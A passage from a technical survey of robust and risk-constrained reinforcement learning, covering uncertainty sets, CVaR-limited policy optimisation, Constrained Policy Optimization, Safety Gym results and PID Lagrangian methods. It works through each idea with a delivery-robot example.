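Planning for the worst transition model can be NP-hard when the uncertainty set is arbitrary. In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) credit this result to Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and to Wiesemann and colleagues. Even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément shows this by adapting a proof by Goh and colleagues, which uses the same road-map puzzle as Feinberg's proof about deterministic policies.

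Towns are again states and the agent earns 1 whenever it is in its home town, but now it has no choices. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities on the roads *into* each town must also sum to 1. This condition links the states, so the set is not rectangular. It also means that with N towns the agent takes at most N steps on average to return home. Nature minimises the return by keeping the agent away from home for as long as possible. The return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γ^N), and nature can reach this bound only by sending the agent home after exactly N steps every time, which requires a tour of all the towns. Computing the worst-case return would therefore solve the puzzle.

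Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed set of transition models, the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set's convex hull is rectangular by state. The convex hull is the set together with all mixtures of its members. Particular problems may still be easy with sets that lack this property. Ma and colleagues describe "d-rectangular" sets for problems where a few known features determine the transitions linearly. These sets confine the uncertainty to those few dimensions, so robust value iteration can be used with large state spaces.

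Even rectangular problems are less convenient to solve than ordinary ones. An ordinary Markov decision process can be solved with a compact linear program, but the robust version in Grand-Clément's notes, for sets that are rectangular by state and action, has separate variables for each deterministic policy. With two actions in each of 30 states, there are more than a billion such policies. Value iteration avoids this, but Derman and colleagues point out that its max-min steps still limit the size of problem it can handle. Later methods using neural networks often train an adversary to approximate the minimisation.

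### How large the set should be

Designers can build the set from data. Suppose the robot has had 4 accidents in 200 trips. The best guess for the accident probability is 0.02, and a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) runs from about 0.008 to 0.050, close to the range in the table above. With 40 accidents in 2,000 trips, the best guess is the same, but the interval narrows to 0.015 to 0.027. Fast is then worth about 7.3 in the worst case and beats Slow, so the robust choice becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates.

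Grand-Clément states that if the set contains the true model, the policy's true return is at least the worst-case return that the planner computed. A procedure that produces a set containing the true model 95% of the time therefore produces a valid lower bound at least 95% of the time. This holds only if the data come from the environment where the agent will work. Two thousand trips on dry floors provide little information about wet ones, so designers who expect wet floors have to widen the set by judgement.

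The guarantee also requires the set to contain the true model for every state and action at once. If 100 independent intervals each have a 95% chance of containing the true value, the chance that they all do is about 0.6%. A simple way to be 95% sure of all of them is to build each at 99.95% confidence. For the robot with 4 accidents in 200 trips, this raises the upper limit on the accident probability from 0.05 to about 0.09 and lowers the worst-case value of Fast from 5 to about 1.

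### When everything goes wrong at once

The main practical objection to rectangular sets is that they are too pessimistic. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, argue that such a set in effect assumes that all parameters take their worst values together, which rarely happens. They keep a separate uncertainty set for each state but allow at most D states to deviate from the nominal model. Setting D to 0 gives ordinary planning, and setting it to the number of states gives the usual robust problem.

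They also show how to choose D. If state s deviates with probability α_s, independently of the others, and m = Σ α_s is the expected number of deviations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of deviations is no more than

m + ⅓ log(1/δ) ( 1 + √(1 + 18m / log(1/δ)) ).

If each of 100 states deviates with probability 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 13.5. A planner that allows for 13 deviations is therefore protected with 99% probability and does not need to prepare for all 100 states to deviate.

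The cap couples the states, so the set is no longer rectangular. If nature must choose the deviating states in advance, the problem is NP-hard even when each state's set is a line segment between two points, although it becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. Mannor and colleagues therefore also consider a version in which nature decides as the task unfolds, the agent sees each deviation after it happens, and D limits the number of time steps with a deviation. Dynamic programming then works if the state includes the number d of deviations still available. At each step with d ≥ 1, the agent chooses the action that maximises the smaller of two values:

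- the value under the nominal model, with d deviations left;
- the value under the worst model in the state's set, with d − 1 left.

When d = 0, only the nominal value counts.

Suppose the robot makes ten trips. The accident probability on Fast is 0.02, but it may be 0.05 on up to two of them. Always taking Fast is then worth at least 8 × 8 + 2 × 5 = 74, compared with 60 for always taking Slow. With a rectangular set, the probability could be 0.05 on all ten trips, so Fast would be worth only 50 in the worst case and a robust planner would choose Slow. Always taking Fast has the better worst case as long as the probability can be 0.05 on no more than six trips.

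Mannor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop that orders stock daily for 100 days. It usually has about ten customers a day, but occasionally a rush brings twenty. Over 100,000 simulated runs, a plan that allowed for roughly the expected number of rushes did about as well as the best policy for someone who knew how likely a rush was. Planning for no rushes did worse, and so did planning for one every day. The simulation favoured the method because the rushes were independent, as the formula for D assumes. A single cause, such as worn tyres, can make every corridor more dangerous at once, and a cap calculated by assuming independence would then be far too low.

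The agent must also be able to recognise a deviation. Mannor and colleagues' examples, a storm on a helicopter's route and a stock market crash, are easy to recognise. A rise in the robot's accident probability from 0.02 to 0.05 is much harder to notice, because most trips would still end safely.

In 2016 the same researchers generalised the cap to "k-rectangular" sets. Nature's choices in some states may restrict its choices in others, but the choices that remain always form one of at most k possible sets, so the planner can record in the state which set remains. An ordinary rectangular set has k = 1, and a cap of D deviations has k = D + 1, because anywhere from 0 to D deviations may be left. Grand-Clément lists k-rectangular sets among the few non-rectangular classes that remain tractable, though only under additional assumptions about the model.

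## 2000 to 2017: limits on the tail of the cost

A limit on expected cost permits almost any disaster that is rare enough. One remedy is to make large costs count for more than their share of the average. Howard and Matheson did this in 1972 with an exponential utility, which Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, count among the earliest risk measures for Markov decision processes. With a logarithm to bring the result back to units of cost, it is

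(1/η) log E[ e^(ηC) ], with η > 0.

For η close to 0 this is nearly the mean cost, and for very large η it approaches the largest possible cost. Apart from the sign, it is the expression from the KL ball, with η = 1/θ. It also suits dynamic programming, because e^(η(a+b)) = e^(ηa) e^(ηb), so the costs already incurred multiply every option's score by the same factor. Without discounting, the agent can therefore ignore them when it chooses.

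Choosing η is difficult. The Fast route scores about 3.4 with η = 0.01, 27 with η = 0.05 and 61 with η = 0.1, and few people could say which value of η expresses their attitude to accidents. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues say this difficulty led researchers to study other measures.

### The probability of an error state

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, defined risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, and looked for good policies that keep it below a threshold. This probability has a value function of its own, separate from the one for reward:

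ρ(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [ 1 if s′ is an error state, otherwise ρ(s′) ].

An agent can learn ρ without a model, the same way it learns to predict reward. After each step it moves its estimate of ρ(s) a little towards 1 if it has reached an error state, and otherwise towards its estimate of ρ(s′). Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm then weights the risk against the original value function. They applied it to a tank that receives irregular inflows and feeds a distillation column. An earlier solution to this control problem relied on assumptions about the model, some of which the learning algorithm did not need.

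The algorithm looks for deterministic policies, which can earn less reward than randomised ones. If the delivery robot's accident probability must not exceed 0.01, the only deterministic policy within the limit is "always Slow", which earns 6, while a policy that tosses a coin earns 8. Learning ρ also requires accidents. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that the agent must repeatedly visit error states such as car collisions, helicopter crashes or bankruptcies before it can learn to avoid them. Every error state counts as 1, so a scratched wheel counts as much as a destroyed load.

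### A formula for the worst 5%

Engineers call a limit on the probability of a large cost a chance constraint, and it amounts to a limit on VaR. Only 2% of trips on the Fast route end in an accident, so its VaR at α = 0.05 is 0, and no VaR limit at that level would stop the robot from taking it. Over three trips, the chance of at least one accident is 5.9%, and the VaR of the total cost is 100, the same as for a certain accident. CVaR cannot jump in this way, because the CVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the CVaRs. Each Fast trip has a CVaR of 40, and the CVaR for three trips is about 102, which is less than the sum of 120.

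CVaR looks awkward to optimise, since its definition refers to VaR and both change whenever the policy does. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed this obstacle in 2000 with the formula

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[ (C − ν)⁺ ] / α },

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Think of ν as an allowance, with any cost beyond it charged at 1/α times its amount. A slightly larger allowance adds to the first term and reduces the second in proportion to P(C > ν)/α. For a continuous distribution the two effects balance when P(C > ν) = α, so the best ν is the VaR. On the Fast route, for ν between 0 and 100, the expression is

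ν + 0.02 × (100 − ν) / 0.05 = 40 + 0.6ν,

and it rises steeply when ν is negative. The minimum is 40, at ν = 0. Counting gives the same answer: of the worst five trips in a hundred, two cost 100 and three cost nothing.

For a fixed ν, the formula requires only the ordinary expectation of (C − ν)⁺, which a program can estimate from sampled episodes. The formula is also convex in ν. A policy satisfies CVaR_α(C) ≤ d exactly when some ν makes the formula's value at most d, so an algorithm can search for the policy and ν together.

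If the robot takes the Fast route with probability p, an accident has probability 0.02p and the CVaR is 40p. A CVaR limit of 10 therefore allows Fast a quarter of the time, for a reward of 7. The budget of 1 on expected cost allowed it half the time, for a reward of 8.

In this example the CVaR is the mean multiplied by 20, because accidents are always rarer than 5%, so a limit of 10 on CVaR is the same as a budget of 0.5 on the mean. CVaR does distinguish the Fast route, where it is 40, from a corridor that costs 2 on every trip, where it is only 2. But it is also 40 for an accident that costs 10,000 and is a hundred times rarer, so CVaR, like expected cost, doesn't distinguish the two accidents. With α = 0.0002 their CVaRs are 100 and 10,000, but an estimate then depends on two episodes in ten thousand.

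### Learning under a CVaR limit

Chow and Ghavamzadeh published a first learning algorithm for this problem in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014), and the 2015 paper with their colleagues extended it. They put Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula into a Lagrangian, which for an agent that maximises return is

L(π, ν, λ) = J_r(π) − λ ( ν + E[ (C − ν)⁺ ] / α − d ).

In each iteration the agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm makes three updates:

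- It lowers ν if fewer than a share α of the episodes cost at least ν, and raises it if more do.
- It gives each episode a score, the return minus (λ/α)(C − ν)⁺, and changes the policy so that episodes with high scores become more likely.
- It adjusts λ as for a limit on expected cost, but compares the estimated CVaR with d.

The policy update needs no transition model. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on the policy's parameters. The gradient of the logarithm of that product is therefore Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), which the agent can calculate.

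The three quantities affect one another, so the algorithm updates them at different speeds. At iteration k the step sizes could be k^(−0.6) for ν, k^(−0.8) for the policy and 1/k for λ. Each step size shrinks slowly enough for its quantity to reach any value and fast enough for the noise to average out, and the ratio of each step size to the previous one in this list tends to 0. In the long run, ν settles at the VaR of the current policy before the policy has moved much, and the policy settles before λ has moved much. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy. They also give actor-critic versions, which learn during the episode and add a critic on a fourth, faster timescale.

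The word "locally" matters because strong duality can fail when the limit is on CVaR. It holds for a limit on expected cost because expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure. CVaR is a minimum of linear functions, one for each ν, so it is concave, and the policies that satisfy the limit need not form a convex set. Suppose that α is 0.01 and the limit is 50. The robot's CVaR is then 200p up to p = ½ and stays at 100 beyond that, so the best permitted policy takes Fast a quarter of the time and earns 7. But the lowest value of the dual function g is 8, at λ = 0.04, where "always Slow" and "always Fast" tie and both beat the mixture. The duality gap is therefore 1, even though randomised policies are allowed. With λ = 0.02, small changes to the mixture leave L at 7, so the mixture is a local solution, but switching to "always Fast" would raise L to 9.

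Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, object that nobody has shown an exact relation between this Lagrangian and the constrained problem. They avoid this difficulty by fixing ν first, which makes the constraint linear again, and prove strong duality for each ν at which some policy strictly satisfies the constraint. They then search over ν outside the Lagrangian. In the example, ν = 0 gives the right answer of 7. This method takes more computation, because every change to ν or λ requires an approximately optimal policy.

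### Why the policy has to remember the cost so far

With CVaR, the agent needs to know the cost it has incurred so far as well as its current state, whereas the current state is enough under a limit on expected cost. Suppose that ν is 50, that each unit of cost above ν subtracts 2 from the score, and that the robot reaches a junction where a shortcut costs 30 and earns an extra 4. If the robot has incurred no cost so far, the shortcut brings the total to 30 and there is no penalty. If it has already incurred 40, the total becomes 70 and the penalty is 40. The robot should take the shortcut only in the first case, even though its location and battery level are the same in both.

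Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that the time step, the current state and the accumulated cost are all the agent needs from its history. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues therefore add the remaining allowance to the state. It starts at ν, and after a cost c it goes from b to (b − c)/γ, where dividing by γ compensates for the discounting of later costs. At the end of the episode, the agent receives a penalty of λ/α for every unit by which the allowance is below zero. For any given ν and λ, the problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process with an ordinary Bellman equation, and a critic can learn its values.

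### A buyer and an advertiser

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues tested the algorithms on a problem in which a buyer has to buy goods within 20 steps. At each step the price doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35, and waiting costs 0.1. The buyer minimises expected cost, either without a limit, with a limit of 3 on the average cost in the worst 5% of cases, or with a chance constraint that the cost may reach 3 in at most 5% of cases. Training used 500,000 simulated episodes, and the evaluation of each final policy used 10,000.

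| Algorithm | Limit | Mean cost | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic | none | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.34 | 2.21 |
| Actor-critic | chance constraint | 1.82 | 4.01 |

The last row shows the weakness of VaR in practice. The policy satisfied its chance constraint, with a VaR of 2.30, but its worst 5% of cases cost more on average than those of the actor-critic policy with no limit. The CVaR limit worked, but inefficiently. The policy gradient version's average cost was 70% higher, and its cost was nearly constant at 2, although the limit allowed up to 3. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues attribute this to local optima.

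Their second test used a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. The policy chose among four types of advertisement over 15 steps to maximise clicks while keeping the average for the worst 5% of visitors above 0.12. With the policy gradient, the limit lowered mean clicks from 0.40 to 0.29, and the reported tail average rose from 0.04 to 0.13. These tail figures are hard to accept as reported, because if a click earns 1, a discounted mean of 0.29 implies that more than 60% of visitors never click, so the worst 5% must average 0. The test with the buyer is therefore better evidence.

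### The adversary inside CVaR

CVaR can also be written as a maximum:

CVaR_α(C) = max over ξ of E[ ξC ], subject to 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

Here ξ assigns a multiplier to every outcome. An adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, provided the probabilities still sum to 1, and CVaR is the highest expected cost the adversary can cause. With α = 0.05, the largest multiplier is 20. On the Fast route, the adversary raises the accident probability from 0.02 to 0.4 and lowers the probability of a safe trip from 0.98 to 0.6, which makes the expected cost 40. Someone who trusts the accident probability of 0.02 but fears the worst 5% of trips will therefore value the route the same as someone who cares only about the average but suspects the accident probability could be as high as 0.4.

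*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended this to tasks with many steps. The adversary may change the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the multipliers along any path must not exceed 1/α. If this limit is 20, the adversary can multiply one transition's probability by 20 and leave the others unchanged, or multiply each of two by about 4.5. A rectangular uncertainty set would let it use the full factor at every step. Like Mannor and colleagues' cap on the number of deviations, the shared limit rules out the worst case happening at every step.

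They tested this on a simulated vehicle in a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each step adds 1 to the cost, a collision adds 40 and ends the trip, and 5% of moves go in a random direction. Using the same map, they computed one policy that minimised expected cost and another that minimised CVaR with α = 0.11. To simulate errors in the map, they then shifted each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability ½, and ran each policy 400 times over 20 such maps. The expected-cost policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's cost was only 4% higher, at 18.9 compared with 18.1.

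This is a large gain for a small sacrifice, but it comes from one map and one value of α. The theorem does not fully explain the gain, because its adversary, like one restricted to a KL ball, cannot give positive probability to events that had zero probability. A shifted obstacle does exactly that, causing collisions in cells where the original map had none.

### Measuring risk once or at every step

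CVaR over a whole episode is time-inconsistent, which means that, as in Haviv's example, the plan that is best at the start may no longer look best later. Suppose the robot minimises the CVaR of its net loss, which is cost minus reward. A trip on Slow has a loss of −6, a safe trip on Fast −10 and an accident 90. Suppose also that one trip in twenty begins with a breakdown that adds 200 to the cost, after which the robot still has to choose a corridor.

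At the start, the worst 5% of trips are exactly the ones with a breakdown, so the CVaR is the *mean* loss on those trips. This is 192 if the robot takes Fast after the breakdown and 194 if it takes Slow, so the best plan is to take Fast. But once the breakdown has happened, the loss from it is the same for both corridors. If the robot now measures the worst 5% of what lies ahead, it gets 30 for Fast and −6 for Slow, so it switches to Slow.

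Chow, Tamar and colleagues handle this by adding the current value of α to the state. After each step, the new α is the old one times the adversary's multiplier for the state the agent has reached. A breakdown has a multiplier of 20, so α rises from 0.05 to 1, and a robot with α = 1 minimises the mean and sticks to the plan. Their algorithm stores a value for every state at a range of α levels, and 21 levels were enough for the grid. The recursion is exact for a fixed policy. But in 2023 Hau and colleagues disputed the claim that it also finds the best policy, because the adversary's multipliers depend on the policy and the order of the two optimisations can't always be swapped. Tracking accumulated cost avoids that problem.

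The other solution is to nest the risk measure. The agent applies CVaR to the cost of the last step, adds the result to the cost of the step before, applies CVaR again, and so on back to the start. In the breakdown example, it chooses Slow from the beginning and has no reason to switch later. But nesting can be extremely pessimistic. If the robot makes ten trips on the Fast route, the mean total cost is 20 and the average of the worst 5% of totals is about 134. The nested measure is 10 × 40 = 400, which would be the mean total cost if the accident probability were 0.4 on every trip. Chow, Tamar and colleagues cite a proof by Osogami that nested risk is equivalent to a robust problem with a rectangular uncertainty set.

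Applying the risk measure once, to the total cost of an episode, suits designers who can fix a policy in advance and want to know about the worst 5% of episodes. Nesting the measure, by applying it at every step, makes more sense when somebody will reconsider the decision at each step and must be able to justify each choice at that point.

Lee and colleagues use a third approach, which applies CVaR to the occupancy measure, so the limit covers the worst 5% of moments, whichever episodes they fall in. This suits a speed limit, where each moment of speeding matters, but it does not distinguish harm concentrated in one episode from the same harm spread over many. In four simulated navigation tasks, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm had average costs between 38 and 207, while theirs had zero in all four. Their algorithm's reward was much lower in one task (2.6 against 24.3) and higher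 in another (2.4 against 0.9). Each average covers only ten episodes. A robot that always takes the Fast route has an 82% chance of ten trips without an accident, so these zeros do not rule out rare failures.

### Most samples do not count

Suppose a batch contains 400 trips on the Fast route. The CVaR gradient uses only the worst 5%, or 20 trips, and weights each by C − ν. About eight of these will be accidents. The other twelve cost 0, which is also the value of ν, so their weight is zero and the agent learns about the tail from the accidents alone. With a batch of 20 trips, it will see no accident two times in three, and the algorithm will then lower λ as if the route were safe.

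A standard remedy is importance sampling. The program draws episodes from a distribution in which disasters are more common, then weights each one by the ratio of its true probability to its altered one, which keeps the average correct. Prashanth (2014), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, added this to an algorithm much like that of Chow and Ghavamzadeh. The usual scheme requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't have, so he proposed a heuristic that uses the policy's action probabilities instead.

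Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) showed in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that agents that maximise the average of their worst returns can fail to learn from their own successes. In their maze, reaching the target earns 16 points and each step subtracts 1, up to a maximum of 32. A short path passes a place where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a payment that averages 32. The short path has the highest average return overall, but a longer path that avoids the guard has the highest average over the worst 5% of episodes.

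The standard algorithm learned neither. In most training steps, all of the worst 5% of episodes had reached neither the guard nor the target, so they had the same return of −32. The gradient depends on differences between returns within the tail, and there were none. The agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these were never among the worst 20 of 400, so the algorithm discarded them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". They prove that if a share β of episodes, larger than α, has the same lowest return, the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

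n e^(−2N(β−α)²),

where N is the batch size. With N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, it is below one in ten million even after a million steps.

The paper's remedy, CeSoR, starts with α = 1, so that it learns from every episode, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. It also uses a sampler that learns which conditions lead to low returns, such as a guard who is often present and charges a lot, and makes them more frequent in training. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original conditions, in case the dangerous ones change as the agent improves. The agent learned the long path only when both methods were used. With only the gradual change in α, it learned the short path, and with only the sampler, it still failed to learn from its successful episodes.

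In a driving simulation where the agent follows an erratic car, CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes (α = 0.01) by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR algorithm did worse in that tail than an agent trained on the mean. In a third test, on assigning servers to user requests, the standard algorithm kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more when demand rose suddenly.

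Blindness to success should be less severe under a CVaR *constraint*, because the return term in the Lagrangian uses every episode and only the λ term is computed from the tail alone. Tail samples are still scarce, and CeSoR can help with this only where the designers control the training conditions and know which ones to vary, because it cannot oversample a hazard that those conditions leave out.

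## From 2017: constraints in deep reinforcement learning

A linear program needs a variable for every state-action pair, which is infeasible for a robot with a camera or dozens of sensors. Deep reinforcement learning instead represents the policy as a neural network and improves it in small steps, using episodes the agent has just run. The cost limit has to influence each step, even though the transition model is unknown and every cost estimate is noisy.

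### The primal-dual loop

Most algorithms use the Lagrangian and change the policy (the "primal" variable) and the multiplier λ (the "dual" one) in turn. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. The program estimates J_r and J_c from the average reward and cost of those episodes, and trains a critic for each.
3. It changes the policy in the direction that increases reward minus λ times cost.
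4. It updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a small step size.

Step 3 can use almost any ordinary algorithm. Two common choices are trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler related method. Kushwaha and colleagues show that Step 4 is gradient descent on the dual function g(λ), whose slope is d − J_c. That slope is correct only if the policy is already the best one for the current λ, which it rarely is after a single policy update.

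As with a CVaR limit, a batch with no accidents lowers λ, even if the policy is exactly on budget. A small η limits the effect of one unlucky estimate, but it also slows the response to a real violation. Achiam (2021) reports in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that λ never enforces the limit if η is too small, and that the agent overreacts to violations and becomes too cautious if η is too large.

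Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor's *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) is an actor-critic version of the loop, in which one critic learns the value of the combined reward r − λc. They proved that, under certain assumptions, it converges to a policy within the limit. One of these assumptions is that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) that when λ changes this slowly, the agent may run many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

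Strong duality holds for the full set of policies but might fail for a neural network, which can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues showed in 2019 that the duality gap is small if the network can come close to any policy, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to the approximation error. Suppose the robot's network can produce only the probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. The best permitted choice is to take Fast with probability 0.45, for a reward of 7.8. The lowest value of g is still 8, so the gap is 0.2, and it halves if the probabilities are twice as close together. However, the theorem compares the best achievable values, which gradient steps on a neural network may not find.

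### Constrained Policy Optimization

The loop is meant to satisfy the constraint at the end of training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) aims for every policy during training to satisfy it, at least approximately. Its algorithm, CPO, therefore has to predict the cost of a new policy before the agent tries it.

The prediction uses the advantage A_c(s, a), which is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s compared with what the current policy π_k would incur there on average:

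J_c(π) ≈ J_c(π_k) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[ A_c(s, a) ], with s from π_k and a from π.

The two sides would be exactly equal if the states also came from the new policy π, but the agent has data only from states that the *old* policy visits. In the earlier example, the robot reaches a second junction with probability p and takes a hazardous shortcut there with probability q. Under the old policy both are 0.1, so the probability of the shortcut is 0.01. If the new policy raises both to 0.2, the true probability is 0.04, but the formula gives 0.03 because it weights the increase in q by the old probability of reaching the second junction. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent method that builds on CPO, describes such a surrogate as a valid first-order approximation, meaning that its value and gradient are correct at the current policy and its error grows with distance from that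 policy.

CPO therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one. Each update solves

maximise E[ A_r(s, a) ]

subject to J_c(π_k) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[ A_c(s, a) ] ≤ d and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ.

The last condition defines the trust region, the set of policies near enough for the prediction to be useful. The paper proves that the cost of the next policy is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_c is the largest size, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions.

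The robot's delivery trip is a single decision, with no later states to introduce error, so the bound is d. If the robot starts by taking Fast 30% of the time and δ is 0.01, exact updates raise this to 37%, then 43%, then 50%. The trust region limits the first two updates, and the budget limits the third.

The bound is much weaker for longer tasks. The experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, which makes the permitted excess about 5,600 times ε_c. Each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, so the largest possible discounted cost is 200. When ε_c exceeds 0.036, the permitted excess is greater than 200 and the bound rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never exceeds the limit, in which the predicted cost includes a penalty for divergence between the old and new policies. With γ close to 1, however, the penalty is so large that the policy would hardly change,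 so they chose the trust region, which allows larger steps.

The practical algorithm also approximates the return and cost as linear in the network's parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic. Each update is then a small convex problem with one multiplier for the cost limit and another for the trust region. When there is only one cost limit, a formula gives the solution. A line search then shortens the step until the batch's estimates satisfy both the cost limit and the trust region. If an earlier bad step has left the policy so far above the cost limit that no policy in the trust region can meet it, CPO uses that update only to reduce cost.

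Unlike the primal-dual loop, CPO recalculates its multiplier from scratch in each update. It can therefore respond to a violation immediately, but the multiplier carries over no information about past violations. If a batch of 100 trips contains no accident and CPO estimates costs from that batch alone, the constraint doesn't limit the update, and the robot moves from 50% to 57%, which raises its expected cost to 1.14.

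### A reversal between 2017 and 2019

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In one task the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area, and in the other it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the cost near the limit throughout training. The primal-dual loop usually reached the limit in the end, but strayed far from it on the way. In one case the ant seemed to be within its limit until around iteration 350, when it learned to run and the right value of λ rose faster than the loop could adjust it. Starting with λ at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks, but could reduce the return substantially.

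They also tried fixed penalties in the circle task. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it learned to avoid costs but earned no reward. This is the same sensitivity to the weight that the robot's corridor shows at λ = 2, here with a neural network.

Two years later, the comparison had the opposite result on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks for measuring how well agents respect constraints while they learn. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target while avoiding hazardous areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout is random and changes every episode. The robot can be a simple point that turns and drives, a car, or a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each combination of robot and task has two levels of difficulty with constraints, which makes 18 environments.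 The benchmark experiments allowed an average of 25 steps with an unsafe interaction in each 1,000-step episode.

Achiam's thesis gives the results, averaged over all 18 environments with three training runs in each. The figures are relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Average cost during training |
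|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The plain primal-dual loop removed nearly all the excess cost, but CPO failed to enforce the limit in almost every environment. CPO's predicted cost stayed within the limit, so Achiam attributes the failure to the prediction, the weakness that the two junctions illustrate. He concludes that these environments are harder than those in the 2017 paper.

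The Safety Gym experiments may understate CPO's performance because they left out part of the 2017 version. That version usually added to the cost a learned prediction of whether the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, and this extra margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors. Achiam also warns that the researchers tuned all the algorithms by hand and may not have found the best settings for any of them.

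The multiplier methods kept costs low but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return on average, and with Doggo they earned 5% of PPO's return or less. Ordinary PPO taught Doggo to walk, but the constrained algorithms could not teach it to walk safely, and a robot that stays in place satisfies almost any limit on collisions.

Stooke and colleagues reported better scores than these on the same tasks in 2020, and recent work often uses Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym.

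### Why the multiplier oscillates

The primal-dual loop tends to overshoot the limit, overcorrect, and overshoot again. The robot shows why. Let x = p − ½ be the distance of its policy from the half-and-half solution, and y = λ − 2 the distance of the multiplier from the right price. If p follows the slope of the Lagrangian at speed a, and λ follows the violation at speed b, then

dx/dt = −2a y and dy/dt = 2b x.

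These are the equations of a frictionless pendulum. While the robot takes Fast too often, λ rises, but p starts to fall only once λ passes 2. λ peaks when the cost returns to the limit, so the robot keeps shifting towards Slow. The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, and the oscillations never die out. With finite steps, they can grow.

Stooke and colleagues found the same quarter-cycle lag when training Doggo, and recognised it from control engineering. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so the loop amounts to *integral* control, which tends to oscillate when badly tuned. Platt and Barr had shown in 1988 that such a system converges if the curvature of the objective and the constraint damps the oscillation enough. The robot's reward and cost are linear in p, so they have no curvature to damp it.

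The standard remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. With Δ_k = J_c(π_k) − d for the violation at iteration k,

λ_k = max(0, K_P Δ_k + K_I Σ_{j≤k} Δ_j + K_D (Δ_k − Δ_{k−1})).

The proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost comes down. For the robot, the equation of motion becomes

d²x/dt² + 4aK_P dx/dt + 4ab x = 0.

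The proportional term, with coefficient K_P, adds the missing damping. If K_P is too small, the robot's behaviour still oscillates, though less each time. If it is too large, the robot approaches the solution slowly. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit, but it may make training unstable.

In the paper's leading example, Doggo pressing buttons, the controller nearly eliminated the swings and greatly reduced violations, but the cost limit was 200, eight times that of the original benchmark. Across their experiments, Stooke and colleagues found that the extra terms improved control of the cost and made the result less sensitive to step size. They also introduced a way to keep the balance between reward and cost the same when the scale of either changes. The controller takes a few more lines of code than the plain loop,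 whereas CPO requires a constrained optimisation and a line search in every update. Achiam, CPO's first author, helped design the controller.

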